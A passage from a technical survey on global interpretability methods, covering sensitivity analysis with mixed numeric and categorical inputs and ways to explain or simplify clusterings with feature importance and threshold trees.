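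The right choice depends on the purpose. A homeowner considering new heating needs to know the size of the jump. A bank studying why its valuations differ across a city needs variance shares, computed with that city's mix of houses. For a reader who wants to understand the whole function, the best picture plots the curve for x and the two values for c on the same vertical axis, since both inputs change the same output. The reader would then see that switching c changes the output as much as moving x across half its range.

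### Finite changes

A forward marginal effect is the change in a model's output when one input of a real case takes a new value and the others stay the same:

effect of a step h in xⱼ = f(xⱼ + h, other inputs) − f(xⱼ, other inputs).

For a categorical input, the new value is another category, such as gas heating instead of oil. This method needs no slopes, works for any predictor function and measures every effect in units of the output. The analyst can average the effects over the data or examine how much they vary between cases to find interactions.

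The ranking of x and c depends on the step size h, which is a weakness, because the analyst can make a step in x as small as they like but cannot shrink a switch of category. In the example, x has a smaller effect than c when h is below 0.5 and a larger effect when h is above 0.5. Some steps also lead outside the support, such as adding 50 square metres to a studio flat, and the analyst should discard them.

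Variance shares are closely related to these effects. If the inputs are independent and the step replaces one input's value with a new random draw from its distribution, half the average squared change in the output equals the variance included in that input's total index. A new draw changes c half the time if p = 0.5, but only 18 percent of the time if p = 0.1. Each change moves the output by 0.5, which gives ½ · 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.0625 and ½ · 0.18 · 0.25 = 0.0225, as above. The variance share is therefore a common measure for numbers and categories, but it combines the size of a change with how often it happens.

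Engineers have long used a version that needs less computation, called the Morris method. It scales every input to run from 0 to 1, changes one input at a time, and divides the change in the output by the size of the step. *Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models* (Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel, 2018) points out that the method is unsuitable for categories because it assumes evenly spread continuous inputs. Dividing by the step would make a change in output between the first and third categories count half as much as an equal change between the first and second.

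### Surrogates that accept both kinds of input

Most trained models run fast enough for an analyst to compute variance shares from them directly. A surrogate is useful when the function is a slow simulation, or when only a table of inputs and outputs is available. The results then describe the surrogate and hold for the original function only as far as the surrogate matches it.

A Gaussian process is a surrogate that predicts the output at a new point from the known outputs at other points, giving more weight to nearby ones. It therefore needs distances, and there is no obvious distance between gas and oil heating. Comlek, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Mixed-Variable Global Sensitivity Analysis For Knowledge Discovery And Efficient Combinatorial Materials Design*, use a process that gives each category a position in a plane and fits the positions to the data. The correlation between the outputs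 at two points is

exp( −Σ φᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)² − Σ ‖z(tⱼ) − z(tⱼ′)‖² ).

The first sum runs over the numeric inputs, each with a fitted scale φᵢ, and the second over the categorical inputs, where z(t) is the position of category t. Categories with similar effects end up close together. The method uses these positions only to make predictions. To compute the variance shares, it samples the original categories, each equally often.

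Sampling the categories equally suits an engineer who is free to choose any option. It is wrong for describing a model on a real population, because it would attribute 43 percent of the variance in the example to c even if only a tenth of the cases had c = 1. Sampling the categories at their real frequencies solves this.

Comlek and colleagues tested the method on the Ishigami function, a standard test case:

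f = sin(x₁) + 7·sin²(x₂) + 0.1·x₃⁴·sin(x₁),

with all three inputs between −π and π. Here x₂ has 44 percent of the variance, x₁ alone has 31 percent, and the interaction between x₁ and x₃ has the remaining 24 percent or so. They turned x₁ and x₃ into categories by allowing between 2 and 20 fixed values of each and hiding the numbers from the Gaussian process. Its variance shares closely matched the true shares of the altered function, and approached those of the original as the number of categories grew.

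The same test shows how much harm cutting a number into categories can do. If x₁ takes only the three values −π, 0 and π, sin(x₁) is always zero, so the function becomes 7·sin²(x₂) and x₂ accounts for all of the variance. With four evenly spaced values for x₁, x₂ would account for only 22 percent. An analyst who bins a numeric input to compare it with the categories may therefore describe a very different function.

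The second test used the Hartmann function, a sum of four exponential terms in six inputs. Comlek and colleagues turned two of the inputs into categories. These two act almost entirely through interactions: in the continuous version, their first-order indices are below 1 percent and their total indices are 40 and 48 percent. The method again matched the true values. Both tests somewhat favour the method, because the hidden numbers behind the categories lie on a line, which fits easily into a plane. Twenty employers that differ in many unrelated ways might not fit into a plane so easily.

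They also applied the method to porous materials made from four kinds of building block, all categorical. The method singled out two of the four. A search that concentrated on these two found the seven best designs after simulating 213 candidates, compared with 232 for an ordinary search. The difference is small and comes from a single comparison.

In *SMT-EX*, Robani, Saves and colleagues (2025) added Shapley values and partial dependence to a software package for Gaussian processes with mixed inputs. They also propose displaying the correlations the process has learned between categories. Readers can use these correlations to group categories that behave alike, which shortens a long list of them.

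Milton and Brown (2025), in *Surrogate GSA with categorical and continuous inputs*, instead treat every combination of categories as a separate output of one Gaussian process, which then has only numeric inputs. For the function f, the two outputs would be the parallel lines x and x + 0.5, so a reader can see at once that x and c do not interact. This representation does not require categories to have positions, and the fit for one combination can draw on data from the others. But each categorical input multiplies the number of outputs, and the six inputs of the car data would produce 1,728.

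### Trees

Decision trees don't need distances, because a split can test whether the floor area exceeds 80 square metres or whether the heating is gas. Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel used trees for screening, which means finding the inputs that an analyst can safely ignore. The standard way to compute first-order and total indices takes n(d + 2) runs for d inputs and a base sample of n. Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel cite a simulation with 30 inputs that needed a base sample of over 130,000, or more than four million runs.

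They compared two methods that average many trees, random forests and Extra-Trees (which choose their cut-offs at random), with the Morris method and with full variance shares. They used three test cases: the Ishigami function, a model of an H1N1 flu pandemic, and the climate-economy model CDICE. Extra-Trees accurately approximated the relative sizes of the total indices and compared well with the Morris method. The Ishigami function has only numeric inputs, so that test does not show how well Extra-Trees rank numeric inputs against categorical ones.

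Ordinary decision trees can inflate the importance of a number or a category with many values. The trees choose the split that fits best, and such an input offers far more possible splits than a yes-or-no input, which gives it more chances to fit the data by luck. A conditional inference tree reduces this bias by using statistical tests to choose the input before choosing where to split it.

Conditional inference trees also help to compute Shapley values when mixed inputs depend on each other. To estimate the expected output for a flat from its floor area alone, the software fits a tree that predicts the unknown inputs from floor area, finds the group of dwellings that the flat falls into, and averages the model's output over the values of the other inputs in that group. This assumes that, within a group, floor area gives no further information about the other inputs. It also requires a separate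 tree for nearly every set of known inputs, or about a thousand trees for ten inputs. Such Shapley values can be nonzero for an input that the model doesn't use, if it is correlated with one that the model does use. They are therefore better suited to describing what can be learned about the output from an input than the predictor function itself.

### Inputs that exist only sometimes

Some inputs exist only when another input has a certain value. Pelamatti (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Hierarchical Variables*, gives the example of a motor's number of pistons, which does not apply if the motor is electric. The type of motor is the parent input and the number of pistons is its child.

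Suppose that half of machines have a heater, with a setting s that is uniform between 0 and 1. The output is s for a machine with a heater and 0 for one without. The average output is 0.5 with a heater and 0 without, so the heater's presence accounts for a variance of 0.0625. The setting adds a variance of 1/12 in half of the machines, or 0.042 overall. The heater's presence therefore accounts for 60 percent of the total variance and its setting for 40 percent.

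Two common shortcuts give misleading answers. The first is to draw a setting for every machine, including those with no heater. Functional ANOVA then assigns 60 percent to the heater, 20 percent to the setting and 20 percent to their interaction, which arises only because a missing heater has no setting. The second is to enter a default setting of 0 for machines without a heater. The output then equals the setting in every row, so the setting has a first-order index of 100 percent and the heater looks unnecessary. Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* that default values hide the influence of parent inputs in this way.

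Pianet and colleagues study a farm simulation with 14 inputs. A farmer can fertilise a field up to three times, so the third date and dose exist only in runs where all three applications happen. They record which inputs are active in each run, use a random forest to discard unimportant ones, and rank the rest with a measure of statistical dependence that accepts both numbers and categories. Finally, they correct for how often each input is active. In the heater example, if only a tenth of the machines had a heater, the setting's share of the total variance would fall to 27 percent, but it would still explain all the variance among machines with a heater, so both figures are worth reporting.

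Pelamatti adapted Sobol indices to parent and child inputs and proposed two ways to estimate them from existing data. The results on toy problems and an industrial data set were easier to interpret, but the estimates had limitations when data were scarce or the inputs were statistically dependent. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) addresses the same problem for the settings used to train machine-learning models, such as the size of a third layer that only some networks have. In its experiments, simple adaptations of existing importance measures gave misleading or uninterpretable results. The paper's replacement accounts for when a setting is active, but it measures importance only among the best-performing combinations of settings, so it does not describe the whole function.

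### What the exact theory covers

Mixing numerical and categorical inputs causes no theoretical difficulty if the inputs are independent. Averaging and subtracting works for both types and gives a unique decomposition. The open questions are about dependent inputs.

For dependent numbers, Ferrere and colleagues proved an explicit result in 2026. They assume that the inputs fill a box, scaled to run from −1 to 1 in each direction, and that the joint probability density p satisfies

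0 < c₁ ≤ p(x) ≤ c₂

everywhere in it. The lower bound rules out impossible combinations, which the categorical theory allows, and the upper bound rules out extreme concentrations. The building blocks for a set S of inputs are, up to a constant factor,

ξ_S(x) = ∏ L(xⱼ) / p_S(x_S),

where the product runs over the inputs in S, each L is a Legendre polynomial of degree 1 or more, and p_S is the joint density of those inputs. Legendre polynomials are a standard family of curves that average to zero over the interval.

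This closely parallels their result for categories, with polynomials in place of the +1s and −1s and a density in place of a probability. But a function of numbers generally needs an infinite series of building blocks instead of a finite number, so Ferrere and colleagues had to prove that the series converges and that small changes in its coefficients cause only small changes in the function.

In experiments on six data sets, main effects and pairs reproduced between 85 and 100 percent of the variance in the models' outputs. Some of these data sets have categorical columns, which the theorem does not cover. One of these, on bicycle rentals, includes the season and whether the day is a holiday. The procedure fits a smooth density to the holiday column, although it has only two values. For boosted trees on the bicycle data, main effects and pairs reproduced 92 percent of the variance. This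 is good evidence that their sum approximates the model, but weaker evidence that the procedure has divided the effects correctly between the inputs.

Two older results do cover dependent mixed inputs, although neither discusses them specifically. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, proved that a unique decomposition exists if, for some constant M > 0 and every division of the inputs into two groups u and v,

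p(x) ≥ M · p_u(x_u) · p_v(x_v).

In words, dependence can make a combination of inputs rarer than it would be under independence, but only down to a fixed fraction. In the theorem, p can be a density for some inputs and a probability for others, so the result applies to mixed inputs. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* reaches a similar conclusion under different conditions, for inputs of almost any type.

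In the function x + 0.5·c, suppose the chance of c = 1 rises linearly from 25 percent at x = 0 to 75 percent at x = 1. The condition holds with M = 0.5. The main effects are still x − 0.5 and 0.5·(c − 0.5), but they are now correlated. Their own variances make up 44 and 33 percent of the total, and the covariance between them contributes the other 22 percent. Chastaing and colleagues add to each part's variance its covariance with the other parts, which splits the 22 percent equally and gives x 56 percent and c 44 percent. This method is a convention, and it can produce negative shares when effects are negatively correlated.

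These theorems guarantee that the parts exist but give no general formula for them. A natural candidate for a number x and a two-valued category c combines the two constructions of Ferrere and colleagues:

ξ(x, c) = L(x) · ( 1[c = 0] − 1[c = 1] ) / p(x, c).

This function has the required orthogonality. Its product with any function of x alone averages to zero by the same cancellation as in the categorical case, and its product with any function of c alone averages to zero because L does. None of these works states or proves that such functions, together with those for single inputs, can represent every function of mixed inputs uniquely and stably, although the main steps of the continuous proof seem to carry over if p stays between two positive bounds.

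| Inputs | Does a unique decomposition exist? | Is there an explicit formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, any mixture | Yes | Yes |
| Dependent categories, all combinations possible | Yes | Yes |
| Dependent categories, some combinations missing | It exists but is generally not unique | Only after an arbitrary choice |
| Dependent numbers, density bounded in a box | Yes | Yes, as an infinite series |
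| Dependent mixture that meets the condition with M | Yes | Not proved |

Even the existence theorems exclude some common tables. If a table contains both a person's age and an "over 65" column, that column is a function of age, and no positive M satisfies the condition. Child inputs cause the same problem, because a machine with a heater setting must have a heater. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* leaves such cases to future work and suggests that they may need a mathematical structure other than the usual list of all sets of inputs. In the heater example, that structure would have one part for the heater and one for its setting, with no separate interaction between them.

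## Clusterings: measuring and simplifying group assignment

A clustering algorithm sorts data into groups without examples of correct answers. A shop might use one to divide its customers into five groups by age, income and spending. Anyone who wants to understand the result as a whole must first choose which of two functions to study. The assignment rule takes one customer and returns a group, with the groups held fixed. The clustering procedure takes a whole data set and returns a partition, a division of all its points into groups.

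The assignment rule is a classifier whose classes came from a clustering algorithm, so it is a predictor function like those in the earlier sections. K-means assigns a point to the cluster with the nearest centre, which is the mean of the cluster's members. A Gaussian mixture model gives each cluster a bell-shaped distribution and assigns a point to the most probable cluster. Spectral clustering groups points through chains of near neighbours. It labels only the points it receives, so the analyst has to add a rule for new ones.

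The two functions can respond differently to the same change. Suppose k-means divides the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11 into two clusters. The centres are 0.5 and 10.5, so the rule puts everything above 5.5 in the second cluster. If 11 changes to 100, the rule still puts it in the second cluster, and the other assignments stay the same. But the best two clusters for the new data are {0, 1, 10} and {100}. The number 10 moves to the first cluster although its value is the same, because its cluster under the full procedure depends on all the other points. A curve over one customer's features can therefore describe the rule but not the procedure.

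Scholbeck, Funk and Casalicchio (2022), in *Algorithm-Agnostic Interpretations for Clustering*, call the two options reassigning and reclustering. They consider small, isolated changes to the data to have a negligible effect on the clusters, which is reasonable for large data sets without extreme values. When they added every combination of two features' observed values to a data set with three clusters, reclustering visibly changed the clusters' shapes and sizes.

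### Cluster numbers and how to compare partitions

The numbers an algorithm gives its clusters are arbitrary. A second run may find the same five groups of customers but number them differently. Ten clusters can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways. Clusterings that differ only in their numbering are equivalent functions, because they put the same customers together. An analyst studying one fixed rule can keep its numbers, but an analyst comparing two clusterings has to remove the effect of the numbering.

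One solution is to match the clusters. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each cluster in one partition with a cluster in the other so that as many points as possible fall in matching clusters. Another is the adjusted Rand index, which ignores the numbers and looks at pairs of points:

adjusted Rand index = (T − E) / (M − E).

T is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both partitions. If A of the N pairs share a cluster in the first partition and B in the second, then E = A·B/N is the value of T expected by chance, and M = (A + B)/2. The index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random partitions with the same cluster sizes.

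Suppose one run divides six customers into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. After matching, five of the six customers, or 83 percent, stay in the same group. For the index, A = 6, B = 7, N = 15 and T = 4, so E = 2.8, M = 6.5 and the index is 1.2/3.7, or 0.32. A reader needs to know which measure a study uses, because the two give very different figures for the same change. Results about a particular cluster also require matching, since the index only describes the whole partition.

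### Reading a fixed assignment rule

For k-means, the rule already has a readable form. A point belongs to the cluster with the highest score, where the score of cluster c is minus the squared distance to its centre μ:

score of c = −Σ (xᵢ − μ_cᵢ)² = −Σ xᵢ² + Σ 2μ_cᵢ·xᵢ − Σ μ_cᵢ².

This is a sum of one-input functions, so k-means is an additive classifier. The term −Σ xᵢ² is the same for every cluster and drops out of all comparisons, just as a function common to all the logits does in a many-class classifier. Only straight lines remain. With centres at (0, 0) and (4, 1), for example, a point belongs to the second cluster when 8x₁ + 2x₂ exceeds 17. The table of centres therefore describes the whole function. (A Gaussian mixture model that gives each cluster its own correlations also has pairwise interactions.)

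This table becomes hard to use when there are hundreds of features, and many algorithms have no such formula. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore adapted three regression tools that only need to query the rule. For permutation importance, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the clustering algorithm once.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature, or of a group of features, among the rows.
3. Assign the changed rows to the original clusters.
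4. Compare the old and new assignments with a score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and take the median score.

The choice of score matters when clusters differ in size. For example, one feature alone might separate 100 points into clusters of 90 and 10. Shuffling that feature gives a point in the large cluster a 10 percent chance of receiving a value from the small cluster, and a point in the small cluster a 90 percent chance of receiving a value from the large one.

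| Cluster | Points | Expected number that change cluster | Share that changes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Small | 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Both | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.82 (micro) or 0.5 (macro) |

The F1 score combines the share of a cluster's original members that remain with the share of its members after reassignment that were already there. Here the two shares are equal. The micro average weights every point equally and equals 1 minus the overall share of points that change cluster, while the macro average weights every cluster equally. Both measure similarity, so a low score indicates that the feature is important.

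The feature determines every assignment, but its importance is only 18 percent because this measure depends on the cluster sizes. If the clusters had 50 points each, the same kind of feature would change 50 percent of the assignments. Variance shares avoid this dependence if the features are independent, though in clustered data they usually aren't. With membership of the small cluster coded as 0 or 1, half the average squared change (the measure used for mixed inputs) is 0.09. The variance of membership is also 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, so the feature's total index is 100 percent.

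Scholbeck and colleagues showed the effect of cluster size using one cluster of 60 points and three of 20. The feature x₁ was the main feature distinguishing three of the four clusters, yet the micro score was 0.58 for both features. The macro score was lower for x₁ (0.43) than for x₂ (0.64), which correctly ranks x₁ first. In a second test with three clusters, even the macro scores were nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.66, but separate scores for each cluster showed a clear pattern.

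| Feature shuffled | F1 for cluster 1 | F1 for cluster 2 | F1 for cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| x₂ | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

Membership in cluster 1 depends on x₁ and not at all on x₂, while membership in cluster 3 depends mostly on x₂. A table like this is much more useful as a global explanation than a single ranking of the features.

The other two tools produce curves. An individual conditional curve shows the cluster assigned to one row as one of its features moves through a series of values. If the algorithm gives degrees of membership, as fuzzy c-means does, each row has one curve per cluster. Averaging the curves over all rows gives the partial dependence. If the algorithm gives only labels, Scholbeck and colleagues plot the most common cluster at each value and the share of rows assigned to it.

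A plot of only the most common cluster can miss large changes in assignment. If raising income moves 40 percent of customers into a small group of big spenders and leaves the rest in one large group, the plot shows the large group at every income level. Plotting the share of rows in every cluster shows the move. This is ordinary partial dependence applied to cluster memberships coded as 0 and 1.

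Average curves can mislead here, as they do in regression. In a simulation with three clusters in three dimensions, the average curve of x₁ for membership of cluster 3 was nearly flat, because strong effects on individual points ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. When Scholbeck and colleagues coloured the individual curves by each point's original cluster, points from the same cluster had similar curves. One average curve per original cluster is therefore a sensible default.

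Scholbeck and colleagues also applied the tools to 569 breast tissue samples with 30 measurements of the cell nuclei. Two clusters found by c-means agreed with the medical diagnosis in 92 percent of cases. Agreement was 89 percent when they clustered again with only the four most important features, and 52 percent with only the four least important. They take this as evidence that reassigning can replace reclustering when choosing features. The evidence is limited because many of the 30 measurements are closely related (the mean and the largest values of the same property, for example), so other sets of four features might also have done well.

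### Removing a feature instead of shuffling it

He and Allen (2026), in *Cluster LOCO*, ask how much a feature contributes to clusters that reappear in new data. LOCO stands for "leave one covariate out", and the method builds on what they call generalizability. In the basic version, Cluster LOCO-Split, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the data into two halves and cluster each half separately.
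2. Train a classifier on the first half to predict its cluster labels from all the features.
3. Apply the classifier to the second half and compare its predictions with the clusters found there, for example with the adjusted Rand index.
4. Train another classifier on the same labels without feature j, and compare its predictions in the same way.
5. The importance of feature j is the resulting increase in error.

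This version keeps the cluster labels fixed and changes only the classifier when it leaves out a feature. The second version, Cluster LOCO-MP, also clusters the data again without the feature. It draws thousands of "minipatches", each a small random selection of rows and features, clusters each one, and matches the cluster numbers to those of a reference clustering. It then trains a classifier on each patch and, for each point, combines the predictions of the classifiers whose patches exclude that point. A feature's importance is the increase in error when only patches without that feature are used.

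Shuffling and removal can give opposite results. Suppose two equally large, tight clusters have centres at (0, 0) and (10, 1), so that x₁ and x₂ contain the same information but x₁ has ten times the range. If a point from the second cluster receives x₁ = 0, it moves to (0, 1) and joins the first cluster. If it receives x₂ = 0 instead, it moves to (10, 0) and stays in the second. A classifier, however, can recover the clusters perfectly from either feature, even when the other is removed. *Explainable cluster analysis* (Quetti, Ballante and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, clustering many random samples and measuring the mutual information (how much knowing one reveals about the other) between each feature and the cluster labels.

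| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments changed by shuffling | 50% | 0% |
| Cluster LOCO-Split | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information with the labels | 1 bit | 1 bit |

All three rows are correct. The rule relies on x₁, neither feature is indispensable, and each is sufficient on its own. Only the first row describes the assignment rule, so shuffling comes closest to functional interpretability in Räz's sense.

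The measures also differ when there are no real clusters. If k-means has to divide a round cloud of points in two, the direction of the cut depends on chance variation in the sample. Shuffling still shows which features this cut uses. Cluster LOCO gives values near zero on average, because a classifier trained on one half of the data predicts the other half's arbitrary cut about equally badly with or without any one feature. This is a good reason to use Cluster LOCO in science, where researchers want to know what supports the groups as well as how a rule assigns points to them.

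He and Allen acknowledge that Cluster LOCO-Split underestimates the importance of correlated features, as in the table, and describe the minipatch version as no longer sensitive to them. A rough calculation suggests that the minipatch version greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each patch contains 20 percent of the features, about 36 percent of patches contain at least one of two identical features. Among patches that lack the first, 20 percent contain the second. Removing the first feature lowers the share of patches with their shared information from 36 to 20 percent, a drop of 16 percentage points, compared with 20 points for a feature with no duplicate.

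### Tests on simulated data and immune cells

In He and Allen's first simulation, three features traced interlocking arcs and two more were noise. Spectral clustering recovered the three true groups perfectly, while k-means reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.40. Cluster LOCO-Split was the only score compared that separated the useful features from the noise and ranked them in the right order. Several of the other scores, including permutation importance, explained the k-means clusters, so their failure was partly due to errors in the k-means clustering.

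Larger simulations had seven clusters of 500 points, ten useful features, and between 10 and 990 noise features. On bell-shaped clusters, the minipatch version found the ten useful features when there were up to about 500 features in total, and did slightly worse with 1,000. Two scores designed for k-means also found them. Permutation importance was among the worst, probably because changing one of ten useful features seldom moves a point across a cluster boundary. On skewed clusters and on interlocking arcs and circles, Cluster LOCO generally did best. The main exception was that IMPACC, an earlier minipatch method, matched or beat it on skewed clusters when at most 5 percent of the features were useful.

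The real dataset contained the activity of 765 genes in 700 immune cells. Biologists usually cluster such cells and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Using the same data for both steps inflates the number of false discoveries, because the algorithm chose the clusters to be different. He and Allen compared this practice with Cluster LOCO-MP and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. Each method listed ten genes for each of ten cell types. Adding up their results gives the following totals out of 100 genes.

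| Method | Clustering used | Known markers of the right cell type | Known markers of other cell types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster LOCO-MP | Hierarchical | 27 | 22 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Neural version of k-means | 16 | 21 |
| Usual tests between clusters | Louvain | 21 | 32 |

Cluster LOCO-MP found the most known markers in total, but it did not do best for every cell type. It found five markers for cytotoxic T cells, where the other methods found one or none, and three for a type of blood stem cell, where they found none. For dendritic cells, the usual tests found eight and Cluster LOCO-MP found five. Cluster LOCO-MP found none for four of the five kinds of T cell. The methods also explained different clusterings, so the totals don't measure the quality of the explanations alone. The lists of known markers are incomplete, so a selected gene that is missing from them is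 not necessarily a mistake.

### Important features are not yet a pattern

Researchers often want to describe what the members of a cluster have in common. In *Beyond Feature Importance*, Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026) tested whether three popular methods can do this. They made 120 artificial data sets, each a single cluster of 500 points with 10 to 100 features, and planted a pattern in two to four of the features. In some patterns these features were all high or all low, in others they rose and fell together, and in others half the points had high values and half had low ones. In each case 80 percent of the points followed the pattern.

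Permutation importance, applied to a random forest trained to recognise the cluster, ranked the right features at the top in 87.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the pattern. However, the gap in importance between the lowest-ranked pattern feature and the highest-ranked other feature was often tiny. It averaged 0.30 for patterns of two high features but only 0.001 for patterns of two high and two low features, so an analyst who didn't know how many features to expect could not have told where the pattern ended.

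Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in the data, ranked features perfectly when they were positively correlated. It found only 5 percent of them when two features were both low, because such a pattern adds little variation. The third method, LIME, explains single predictions by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of a case. It found relevant features but returned a separate rule for each, such as one range for the first and another for the second.

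None of the three recovered a whole pattern, because none showed how the features behave together. Functional ANOVA, which Connor and colleagues did not include in their comparison, might recover more. If cluster membership depends on whether two features have matching values, a classifier that recognises the cluster has an interaction between those features, and plotting that interaction would show the relation.

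Even a complete description of the assignment rule can omit patterns among a cluster's members. For example, their features can be strongly correlated even if the rule uses only distances to centres. An analyst who wants to describe the members must therefore examine their data as well.

### Replacing a clustering with a small tree

An analyst can replace a complicated rule with a simple one instead of explaining it. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) proposed a threshold tree, a small decision tree with exactly one leaf per cluster, in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*. A tree for five clusters has four splits, so it uses at most four features, even if the data have hundreds.

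A simple tree may fit the data less well. In k-means, the cost of a clustering is the sum of squared distances from the points to the means of their clusters. In k-medians, it is the sum of the absolute differences, feature by feature, between each point and the median of its cluster. The loss from using a tree is

cost ratio = cost of the tree's clusters / cost of the best unrestricted clusters.

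The price of explainability is the cost ratio for the best tree on the worst-case data set with k clusters.

An obvious approach, running k-means and training an ordinary decision tree to predict the labels, can produce far worse clusters than k-means found. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of 500 points tightly packed around (−2, 0), another 500 around (2, 0), and two outliers at (−2, v) and (2, v), for some large v. The best three clusters are the two groups and the pair of outliers. An ordinary tree first separates left from right, which sorts nearly all the points correctly but splits up the outliers. With only one split remaining, one outlier must share a leaf with 500 distant points. If v is 100, the tree's k-means cost is about 10,000, compared with about 8 for the best clusters, and it grows without limit as v increases.

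Their own algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization, avoids this:

1. Find k centres with a standard algorithm and label each point with its nearest centre.
2. Consider every split that leaves at least one centre on each side, and count the points that it separates from their own centre. These are its mistakes.
3. Choose the split with the fewest mistakes, and set the mistaken points aside while building the rest of the tree.
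4. Repeat on each side until every leaf contains one centre.

In their illustration with five clusters, the four splits make 1, 2, 12 and 0 mistakes. In the outlier example, the first split is now horizontal and makes no mistakes.

For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that some single split has an objective value at most 2 times the optimum for k-medians and 4 times for k-means. For more clusters, their algorithm's guarantee depends on the depth H of the tree. The tree's objective value is at most 2H + 1 times that of the starting centres for k-medians and 8Hk + 2 times for k-means, where k is the number of clusters. With five clusters, the depth is at most 4, so these factors are at most 9 and 162.

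### The bound for k-medians

Later work greatly improved these limits with a surprisingly simple method, the Random Thresholds algorithm. It repeatedly draws a split at random, with equal probability for all positions that separate at least two of the remaining centres, until each leaf has one centre. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians its expected cost is at most

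1 + H_{k−1}, where H_{k−1} = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1),

times the cost of the clustering it starts from. (H here is the standard symbol for a harmonic number and has nothing to do with depth.) For five clusters the limit is

1 + H₄ = 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 3.08.

The fractions come from the worst case, which has a point at the origin, its own centre at distance 1 along one axis, and four other centres at a very large distance D along four other axes. The first random split has a chance of 1/(4D + 1) of separating the point from its own centre. Otherwise it removes one of the distant centres, and the chance becomes 1/(3D + 1) at the next split, then 1/(2D + 1), then 1/(D + 1). A separation raises the point's distance to its assigned centre from 1 to D. Multiplying this increase by each of the four chances and adding the results gives almost exactly 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 when D is large.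 Adding the original distance of 1 gives 1 + H₄. The difficult part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement is worse.

The limit of 1 + H_{k−1} is exact for the Random Thresholds algorithm, so no analysis can improve it. Other algorithms have little room to do better when k is large, because Gupta and colleagues constructed data sets on which every tree has a clustering cost at least about ln k times the optimum, and 1 + H_{k−1} also grows like ln k. Their result is asymptotic, so it does not show that 3.08 is the best achievable factor for five clusters.

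The algorithm's guarantee holds on average over random splits, so a single run can do worse. An analyst can run it many times and keep the tree with the lowest objective value. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a later proof by Algorithmist, an AI research agent, that the same guarantee is possible without randomness when either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed.

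For k-means, the price of explainability is much higher. Gupta and colleagues show that it lies between a constant times k and a constant times k·ln ln k. The constants are unspecified, so we can't use these bounds to calculate the price for five clusters. Finding the best tree for a particular data set is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of about ½·ln k of the best tree's, for either objective.

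### What the bound tells a user

The k-medians bound holds for any number of points and features, so an analyst knows before seeing the data that some tree with five leaves has a k-medians cost at most 3.08 times that of the starting clusters. Once the tree is built, its actual cost ratio is easy to compute and much more informative than the bound, and it is often far lower. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that when clusters are well separated and have few extreme values, the k-medians ratio can be close to 1 even with many clusters.

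A tree can have a low cost ratio without reproducing the original groups. For example, four points at the corners of a square can be split into left and right pairs or into top and bottom pairs at exactly the same cost, so replacing one partition with the other gives a ratio of 1. But the replacement separates every pair of points that were together, and the adjusted Rand index is −0.5, which is worse than chance. A shop that only wants compact groups of customers can use either partition. But if it has already sent different offers to the original groups, the new partition won't explain who received which offer.

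*SpEx: A Spectral Approach to Explainable Clustering* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) measured this agreement on real data. Its method (unrelated to the SPEX algorithm for text prompts) looks for splits that keep most pairs from the same cluster together. It needs no centres, so it can also fit a tree to spectral clusters. The table gives the adjusted Rand index between the original clusters and the trees' clusters. EMN is an improved version of the algorithm by Dasgupta and colleagues and requires centres, and CART is the ordinary decision tree.

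| Data | Features | Classes | EMN on k-means clusters | SpEx on spectral clusters | CART on spectral clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer samples | 30 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Iris flowers | 4 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Dry beans | 16 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Handwritten digits | 512 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Small photographs | 512 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Newsgroup posts | 768 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

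On the breast cancer data, a single threshold reproduces the k-means clusters exactly. Trees also do fairly well on the flowers and beans, where the ordinary decision tree is about as good as the specialised methods, despite the outlier example. On the last three data sets, the ordinary tree fails almost completely, and even the better trees put many points in different groups from k-means. More leaves would improve the fit but make the tree harder to read. Splits that combine several features can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but each split is then a weighted sum of features, much like the comparison between two centres.

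Whether poor agreement matters depends on how the analyst uses the tree. If the tree replaces the old clustering, it is the new assignment rule, and an analyst who reads it knows that rule completely. If the old clustering stays in use, the tree is only a surrogate, and an index of 0.19 means it is a poor one. The features in the last three data sets are a further problem, because they are the outputs of neural networks that turn images or text into lists of numbers. A split on the 212th number would be hard to interpret even if the tree matched the clusters perfectly.

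## Learned representations: outputs without fixed axes

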